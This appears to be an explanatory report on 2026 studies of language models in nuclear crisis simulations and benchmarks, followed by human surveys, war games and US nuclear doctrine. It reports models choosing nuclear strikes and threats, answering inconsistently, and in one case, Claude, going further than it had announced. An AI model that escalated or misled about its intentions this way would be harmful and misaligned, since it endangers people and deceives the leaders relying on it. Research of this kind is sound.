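The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level. The game each model played against a copy of itself counts as two games, one for each side.

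| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Press reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but the true figure may be lower. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and that 95 per cent of games also reached level 450 or above, which he calls tactical nuclear use. However, levels 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a state that jumped straight to one of them would count as having used a weapon. Payne appears to have found three cases in which such a threat came before any nuclear use.

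Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the bottom row of the table came from the accident rule. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to all-out war (1,000). Some of the paper's footnotes describe the two all-out wars as choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game where it had been briefed that the enemy was preparing to launch.

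GPT-5.2 had still escalated to level 950, where any accident leads to all-out war. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent a turn, a state that stays at that level for three turns runs a 27 per cent risk of all-out war (1 − 0.9^3). This resembles Schelling's slope, where two adversaries can fall into a war that neither chose.

### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games could last up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew they had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

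Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. In one game, Claude was close to winning a turn before the deadline and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the accompanying stories, some of which were extreme. One briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said the enemy was about to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in these games was partly doing what its briefing suggested.

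No model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. For actions at level 450 or above, Payne gives two different figures, 14 and 18 per cent.

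Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's scoring probably explains much of it. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the side that chose the lower option normally lost ground, so neither side could gain by compromising. India and Pakistan stopped fighting in 2025 partly because both governments could claim to have won, which was impossible in this game.

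The rules also made all-out war less dangerous than it would be in reality. The game counted it as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A side that chose it alone could gain enough territory to win before the other could respond, whereas a real enemy could still retaliate from its submarines.

### Single questions about real countries

Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models single questions instead. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The rest are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. They gave every prompt to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

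In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The order of the options changed at random each time. Nobody scored the answers as right or wrong.

One scenario, like the invented war over Taiwan, includes an attack on nuclear forces during a conventional war. Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half the American nuclear arsenal, and some people are calling for a high-yield nuclear response. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons. It rejected a first strike as disproportionate but argued that a conventional response might not convey how serious the threat to America's deterrent was.

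| Model | Recommends a nuclear threat | Recommends nuclear use | Gives the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

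Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of each model's answers on escalation. Nuclear use alone was below 2 per cent for every model.

The models often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who asks once will probably not get that answer, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once, and could then choose which answer to show the leader. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

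How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose one 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, 12 per cent for China and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM did so 55 per cent of the time for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark did not test predictions, but if the same tendency appeared when an American official asked a model what North Korea was likely to do next, the model could overstate how ready North Korea is to use nuclear weapons.

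The wording of the question mattered less, and only for some models. The researchers added one sentence calling the situation a threat to the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possibility. Together, these sentences increased the share of nuclear options from 16 to 24 per cent for DeepSeek, from 13 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 21 to 25 per cent for GLM. The other five models' answers did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers differed significantly from those it gave with neither sentence added.

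A model's advice in a crisis is also a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

### English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's decision. Touchent gave nine models a board game in which two nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for an invented resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. The model is instructed to win, with no mention of civilians or ethics.

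Touchent used three versions of the game to vary how well Alpha was doing. In the first, Alpha is losing badly and only a launch can save it. In the second, the two sides are level. In the third, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of games in which they launched.

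| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Using Japanese instead of English made the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more restrained in at least some versions. It had no clear effect on GPT-5.2 or the four other models that launched most of the time in English.

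Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet in the version where Alpha is already winning. When the question was in English, the model launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. When the question was in Japanese, the rates were 80 per cent and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. But Claude had launched in only 40 per cent of the English games without any instruction about reasoning language, so telling it to reason in English had a large effect too.

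Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, and that the models learned this from their training data. This is plausible but hard to check. The models almost never mentioned Hiroshima, which appeared by name in Japanese only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Another Claude model translated the prompts, and its word choices could have contributed to the effect in Claude, though Gemini also became more restrained.

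### Why the results differ so much

Three models appear in both Jensen and colleagues' benchmark and Touchent's game. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent of its benchmark answers, but launched every time in the English version of the game when the two sides were level. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was under 1 per cent in the benchmark and 83 per cent in the game, and GPT-5.2's was almost zero and 100 per cent. The models were the same, so the difference must come from what the researchers asked and how they ran the tests.

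Payne's models had many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game, which explains some of the nuclear use. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If models chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear use in an average game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47 per cent. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the highest consistent with GPT-5.2's benchmark result, the chance would be 0.3 per cent. The decisions in an actual game are not independent, since a state that has just come under attack is more likely to escalate. Repeated play cannot explain Touchent's results, because his models made only one decision.

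The goal is probably more important. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and nuclear war costs N. A state that is otherwise certain to lose has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it uses a nuclear weapon, and a chance r of starting a nuclear war. Using the weapon is better than losing if

0.5 > r × N.

If r is 10 per cent and N is 20, the expected loss is 2, and the state should accept defeat. In Touchent's game r is zero, because Beta cannot retaliate, so any chance of winning is worth taking. GPT-5.2 wrote in one answer that the game did not penalise a launch. Payne's states could retaliate, but his scoring counted territory but not deaths. The benchmark gave its models no score and asked them what a country should do.

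The benchmark also named real countries. A model advising China can draw on training data about Chinese policy, alliances and earlier crises, while one advising Alpha has little more than the rules. The extra information might make models more careful, but the result for North Korea suggests that a country's reputation can also make them less careful.

The options available to the models also differed. Payne's ladder includes a tactical strike on a military target, with several more nuclear steps before all-out war, so a model could use a nuclear weapon and still describe it as a limited move. The benchmark has only one option for nuclear use, which in the scenario about America's damaged arsenal was a first strike. A fixed list can also leave out the action a model would otherwise have chosen. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19 per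 cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of other answers. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed involved nuclear weapons.

Calling the exercise a game may have affected how the models responded. Touchent called it a game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. Models very rarely refused in the benchmark, which did not use a game, so the exact wording must also have affected whether they answered.

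These differences explain why the studies reach different conclusions about the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons even when they would bring an advantage. Payne thinks the taboo barely restrained his models. Jensen and colleagues find that models readily threaten nuclear use but nearly always avoid it, which is consistent with the taboo. To Touchent, the taboo seems absent in English and present in Japanese. All three may be right about their own tests, but no one knows which test is closest to a real crisis.

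### How the models justified nuclear use

The models gave reasons that human strategists would recognise, most often reputation in the examples Payne quotes. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked on it. It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. It also described limited nuclear use as a way to show that it would not passively accept conventional defeat, while leaving room for de-escalation.

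GPT-5.2 justified using nuclear weapons on the grounds that it had no other way to avoid defeat. It described its tactical strikes as "controlled" and confined to military targets in the disputed territory, but an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. A human leader could easily reason the same way and be just as wrong about whether the war would stay limited.

Gemini argued for striking first because it was running out of time to do so. In another game, it threatened to attack the enemy's cities unless the enemy stopped, and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". It also treated its reputation for being unpredictable as an asset.

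In Touchent's game, the usual argument for a launch in the English answers was that it would remove all risk. Claude Sonnet launched even in some games it was about to win, writing that this would eliminate "any residual uncertainty". In Japanese, Sonnet wrote more often about the people a launch would kill. Claude Opus, facing certain defeat, wrote in one Japanese answer that a nation that chose genocide to win did not deserve victory.

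Some of these reasons came from the briefings. In every game about rising and declining powers, the models talked about closing windows of opportunity, which Payne counts as strong support for theories on that subject. But in one of these games, Claude noted that the scenario said "this opportunity may not come again". Similarly, the briefing for the alliance game said that backing down would make allies defect, so it is not surprising that the models expressed concern about their reputation. The models did not always accept what they read. In a game that began with a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude pointed out, much as Petrov reasoned in 1983, that its intelligence had significant gaps, and it chose to pull its forces back on the first turn.

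It is also unclear how far the stated reasons caused the choices. In Payne's games, the models wrote their assessment and prediction first, and both were included in the prompt for the decision. The assessment is therefore less likely to be an excuse invented afterwards, though the models gave their final rationale together with the choice. GPT-5.2 also repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it the game, but continued to show restraint. Touchent found a closer link between reasoning and choice. In the English games that Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 games in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. But the model produced its reasoning and decision together, so the moral language might reflect the choice rather than cause it.

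### What this means for advice to leaders

The advice a leader gets from one of these models may depend on the facts of the crisis, but also on which model the staff bought, how they described the danger, what language the model reasoned in, and chance. Officials could reduce the effect of chance by asking the same question many times and reporting the whole spread of answers. This would be quick, but it would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

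The deadline results are worrying because real nuclear decisions have deadlines. If a country launches on warning, its leaders have only minutes to decide, and the prompt given to an AI adviser would probably contain both a time limit and a threat to the nation's survival. Payne's results suggest that some models might become much more aggressive under those conditions. They don't establish this, because his deadlines ended the game and nothing afterward mattered, whereas a real government would care a great deal about what happened next.

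Models could also mislead leaders about the enemy. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control, but Claude's reasoning suggests it was deliberate. If two governments relied on different models to interpret each other, each might wrongly assume that the other reasoned like its own model. That could contribute to inadvertent escalation even if both models recommended restraint.

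None of the three studies from 2026 gave the same task to people, so they cannot show whether these models are more or less likely than human advisers to recommend nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but they used older models and included no nuclear options. The 2026 studies also did not test whether a leader would follow a model's advice. A model in a military system that gives it classified reports, special instructions and other software to work with might behave differently from the same model on its own, so Jensen and colleagues want such systems tested separately.

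The small number of games is another limit. Claude avoided all-out war in all 14 of Payne's games, but by the formula used earlier for real crises, its true rate of all-out war could still be as high as 19 per cent. The benchmark has far more answers, but they come from only 76 escalation scenarios, which two people wrote in English.

The newest models in these tests include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released others. Payne says newer versions might behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4 reached level 450 in most of its games, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of the evenly balanced games in English. Each version took a different test, so these results are not evidence that the models became safer and then more dangerous. To measure such changes, researchers would have to test new and old models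 on the same scenarios.

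## How people decide about nuclear threats when AI is involved

People would still make the decisions in a nuclear crisis today, but AI could influence them in two ways. An enemy might give a machine the power to launch its weapons so that its threats are harder to ignore. A government's own AI might supply the reports and options its leaders rely on. Researchers have used surveys and war games to study how people respond in both situations.

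### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked British citizens and members of parliament (MPs) to imagine a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. He says that at the first sign of such an attack, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries.

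In one version of the threat, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI launches a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. Each citizen read one version. The February survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because an automated system might still have an override. In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz had 117 MPs read both versions, in random order, to get more information from a small group.

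| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO attacks | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for Britain joining the attack | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by mistake if NATO holds back | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

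In the 2023 survey, automation made the threat somewhat more effective. Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed an attack, compared with 11 per cent of those who read the other version. But between 42 and 47 per cent, depending on the version, still supported an attack despite the threat.

The nine-point drop among MPs amounts to about ten people changing their minds. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But Schwartz and Horowitz report three results for MPs, and at least one of three independent tests would produce such a fluke about 6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^3). The result is suggestive, but another group of MPs might well respond differently.

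The MPs' answers also don't fit the theory very well. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to work by making the threat more believable, but it made MPs less willing to attack even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry out its threat. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for backing down to a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

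Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to provoke a backlash, raising support for military spending and lowering it for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on citizens' support for either, perhaps because any Russian nuclear threat was alarming enough without automation.

### Why giving up control can make a threat more credible

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy both countries. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats often cite this case, and Schwartz and Horowitz chose a similar situation for their experiment.

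Handing the launch decision to a machine could make a nuclear threat more believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, once a leader activates an automated launch system, the enemy can no longer count on the leader having second thoughts.

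The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, would pass the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an official in a protected bunker if its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it had lost contact with the Soviet leadership. The official could still decide not to launch. Some version of the system may still be active.

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack, so Schwartz and Horowitz call it a defensive system in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). They note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American version. Unlike Perimeter, the system in the Estonia scenario would protect a conquest, and it could launch even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

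Keating (2026) recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that Horowitz considered a similar idea in 2019. In Horowitz's hypothetical, President Kennedy programs the ships blockading Cuba during the missile crisis to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to get through. This could convince Moscow that he is serious, but he would have to trust the machines to interpret every incident correctly. In the real crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who could not contact Moscow nearly fired a nuclear torpedo after American depth charges hit his vessel.

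### Malfunction and bluff

An automated threat loses some of its force if the machine might also launch by mistake. Let q be the chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks and a the chance if it holds back. If nuclear use would cost NATO N and abandoning Estonia would cost it B, holding back is better when

(q − a)N > B.

The case for holding back depends on how much safer it makes NATO. In the 2023 survey, automation raised respondents' average estimate of q by about 12 points and their estimate of a by about 13. By their own estimates, therefore, holding back reduced the danger no more than it did when Putin was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, but otherwise the danger of an accident would remain.

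Russia would also be in danger for as long as it relied on the system. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance each day of misidentifying an exercise or some other flight as an attack. Over 30 days, the chance of a mistaken launch is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99^30). Perimeter would have been harder to set off by accident, because it required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a loss of contact with the leadership.

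Even a much more reliable system might not be worth using. Suppose keeping Estonia is worth 1 to Russia and it would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If automation makes NATO nine percentage points more likely to stay out, as the MPs' result might suggest, Russia gains 0.09 on average. Raising the risk of nuclear war by about one in 1,100 would cancel this gain. That added risk includes both accidents and the chance that NATO attacks anyway and the system carries out Russia's threat.

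A leader who understood this might prefer to bluff by announcing an automated system while secretly keeping an override. The bluff could work even if NATO mostly disbelieved it. Suppose NATO sees a 5 per cent chance of nuclear use if Putin is in control and a 90 per cent chance if a machine is. If NATO thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is automatic, its overall estimate is 22 per cent (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5), more than four times its estimate if it were sure Putin was in control.

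In the experiment, intelligence agencies removed this doubt by confirming that the system was on. In practice, they might be able to confirm that the system existed but not rule out a hidden override in its software. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that uncertainty could weaken the threat, and suggest that a government could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on public statements. A demonstration would be dangerous in a crisis because the enemy might mistake it for preparations to launch.

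### Schneider's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider's war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution give some idea of whether people would hand control to a machine. In autumn 2025, the Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in a game with a fictional scenario set in May 2026. He and a group of congressional staffers and China specialists played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise President Xi Jinping.

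In the scenario, the United States announces a package of missiles for Taiwan. China responds with large military exercises, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier to exercise with Australian and Japanese forces. After a Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter, a Chinese naval commander asks permission to switch on a new AI system that can coordinate the defences of all the ships in the area and fire at threats faster than people can. The system was 95 per cent accurate in tests but has never been used in combat.

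Keating and his colleagues allowed the commander to use the system but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed several people on board. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two countries came close to war.

Every group that played kept a person in control of firing, even as the crisis got worse. This suggests that leaders may be less tempted to automate firing than the game of chicken implies. Horowitz made a similar point in his 2019 paper, writing that few things matter more to armed forces in a crisis than "informational awareness and control over decisions".

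The malfunction in the game appears to have been scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems would fail. But 95 per cent accuracy is low for a system that has to make many judgements. If it identified 20 ships and aircraft, with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

In Schneider's earlier game with 580 players, fear that an enemy could hack their nuclear command system encouraged teams to delegate or automate launch decisions. Players in the Taiwan game were cautious, but they faced a different problem. Their naval AI offered a faster defence and risked starting a war. Automating nuclear retaliation would let a country strike back even if an enemy had cut off its leaders, which was also the purpose of Perimeter. A government might therefore refuse to automate its ships' weapons and still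 automate its nuclear retaliation.

Human control on one side may also do little to help the other side judge whether an attack is nuclear. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear arms control, gave Keating the example of an American attempt to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, and an AI system assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Even if an American officer approves the change, Chinese leaders may have seconds rather than minutes to work out whether they are under nuclear attack.

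### AI and the weaknesses of human judgement

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could cause a nuclear war even if it never launches a weapon or recommends launching one. They think AI could overwhelm leaders with information and make familiar errors of judgement worse. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another is narrow attention, as when a leader trying to save troops gives too little weight to the famine that could follow a nuclear war.

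Slovic and Lin support this with an experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and could choose to end it sooner, with no more American troops killed, by using a nuclear weapon on a major city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million, a drop of only about an eighth for twenty times as many deaths.

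When participants later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the strike that would kill 100,000. The smaller strike apparently looked moderate next to the larger one.

This experiment tested how ordinary Americans respond to accurate casualty estimates and did not involve AI. It shows that accurate information does not by itself prevent numbing. Slovic and Lin infer that false, ambiguous or excessive information from AI would make leaders' judgement worse. They describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects moving missile launchers and a worried official suspects the worst. Their inference is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to give people the same crisis with and without AI and vary how fast the information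 arrives.

The results also suggest that whoever draws up a list of options can influence the choice without recommending anything. An AI system that added a very destructive strike to the list might make a smaller nuclear strike look reasonable. But it could also show the likely deaths from every option side by side, which turned most supporters of the larger strike against it in the experiment. The effect of AI would depend partly on how officials set it up.

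*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which an AI system advised participants in a situation like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. It reports evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People can also trust AI too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study which found that explaining an algorithm's recommendations made people less averse to them and led them to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. That study concerned conventional military decisions, where a mistake would usually do far less damage than in a nuclear decision.

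Officials have already acted on false information from AI. In spring 2026, the United States nearly sent forces to board a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, said an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report. Biddle's (2026) headline, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, is stronger than this evidence supports, because although boarding the ship could have caused a serious crisis, both governments would still have had chances to avoid a war.

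The incident supports Slovic and Lin's warning about false information. It is not evidence about psychic numbing, because nobody was considering large numbers of deaths.

### Expert estimates of the risk

Schwartz and Horowitz cite surveys of 85 experts from around the world, most of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Experts who share this view could still disagree about how much the risk increases. One might think AI makes nuclear war 1 per cent more likely, and another might think AI makes it ten times as likely.

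AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says it is "good news" that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". This prediction is hard to check because it comes without a date or a probability. The article also notes that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions. The setting reflects how worried the Bulletin is and can't be converted into a probability of war.

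American intelligence agencies came closer to a proper forecast during the war in Ukraine. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the agencies at one point put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons as high as 50 per cent if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. That estimate was for a specific event under a specific condition, but it did not concern AI. To isolate the effect of AI, forecasters would have to give two probabilities of nuclear use by the same date, one assuming that nuclear powers rely on AI in a crisis and one assuming they do not.

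An expert workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considered whether a state might use a nuclear weapon to disable an enemy's military AI, since the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can damage electronics. The project concluded that military AI does not make such an attack more likely, and that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter more. This is consistent with the Estonia experiment, because the workshop was about how states respond to AI used in fighting and the experiment was about a threat that AI would carry out.

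### What volunteers can show about leaders

Public opinion can influence leaders who are deciding whether to fight a nuclear power. Schwartz and Horowitz point to experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force if the public supported it. If an automated threat frightened the British public into opposing an attack, the prime minister might find it easier to back down.

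Surveys of citizens also provide some evidence of how leaders think. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that political elites and the public generally respond in similar ways when researchers change a scenario. But other studies have found large gaps between the two groups in their initial support for nuclear use. Surveys of citizens are therefore better evidence of whether automation changes people's minds than of how many leaders would back down. Even the effect of automation on leaders is uncertain here, since it made the threat more believable to citizens but not to MPs. The average MP is also not a nuclear expert and has never had to make a decision about a nuclear threat.

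War games let people discuss a crisis as a group and live with the results of earlier choices, which is hard to do in a survey. But they usually involve far fewer groups than a survey has respondents. If ten groups all kept a person in control of an AI system, the chance that the next group would not could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the formula used earlier for real crises. War on the Rocks notes that human players also have different backgrounds, which no experiment can fully control for.

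Researchers can learn more about the effect of AI by changing one thing between groups. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. In the Taiwan game, as Keating describes it, every group was offered the AI system, so there was no group without it for comparison.

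None of these volunteers faced real danger. Keating and his fellow players made their decisions in a comfortable conference room, and their mistakes killed nobody. That might have made them bolder than real leaders, or having colleagues watch might have made them more careful. They were also probably better rested than leaders several days into a real crisis.

According to Futurism, Schneider has heard military commanders ask for help applying war game results during a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that this misunderstands the games' purpose, which is to study how people think, not to find the best strategy. A commander who learned that every group in the Taiwan game had kept a person in control could not safely conclude that Chinese officers would do the same.

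## How a state might justify nuclear use in an AI-driven war

A government that used nuclear weapons would have to defend the decision to its officers, allies and public, and it would almost certainly call the attack self-defence. It would also need a justification beforehand, because leaders may hesitate to give an order they cannot defend, and officers may hesitate to carry it out.

### Five arguments

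AI could lend support to five arguments for nuclear use.

1. Preventing a rival's permanent dominance. The rival is about to build AI that will put it beyond challenge for ever. Living under its power would be as bad as losing a total war. Only a nuclear attack can stop the project in time.
2. Striking before losing the deterrent. The rival is about to disable the state's nuclear forces, perhaps with AI that finds submarines or breaks into NC3. Without those forces the state cannot defend itself, so it must use them while it still can.
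3. Answering a devastating non-nuclear attack. An AI-run cyberattack has cut off electricity and hospitals for months and killed as many people as a nuclear weapon might. The harm matters more than the type of weapon, and no lesser reply would stop the attacker.
4. Ending a war that the state is losing. The enemy's AI-guided forces are winning a conventional war over something vital. A few nuclear explosions would frighten the enemy into stopping, and would kill fewer people than more fighting.
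5. Acting in a supreme emergency. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used this term in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) for a danger so close and so horrifying that leaders may break even the rule against killing innocent people. The rival's AI poses such a danger, and only nuclear weapons can avert it.

The argument from dominance uses the reasoning of the preventive-war model described earlier. But that model shows at most when an attack would serve a state's interests, not whether the attack would be justified.

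### What American doctrine allows

American policy is unusually explicit about non-nuclear attacks. Under the US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States would consider nuclear use only "in extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* interpreted this to include a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid.

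The previous review, in 2010, also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances but did not give these examples. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the added wording unprecedented, while the US Department of Defense said in 2018 that the wording only clarified long-standing policy. Presidents could perhaps have ordered a nuclear response to these attacks before, but rivals now had a published list of what might provoke one.

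No later policy has removed this option. The Biden administration's 2022 review aimed to move towards using nuclear weapons only to deter or respond to nuclear attack. But it too allowed first use against non-nuclear strategic attacks, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). He is instead leading a less formal review of nuclear strategy. In August, he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same.

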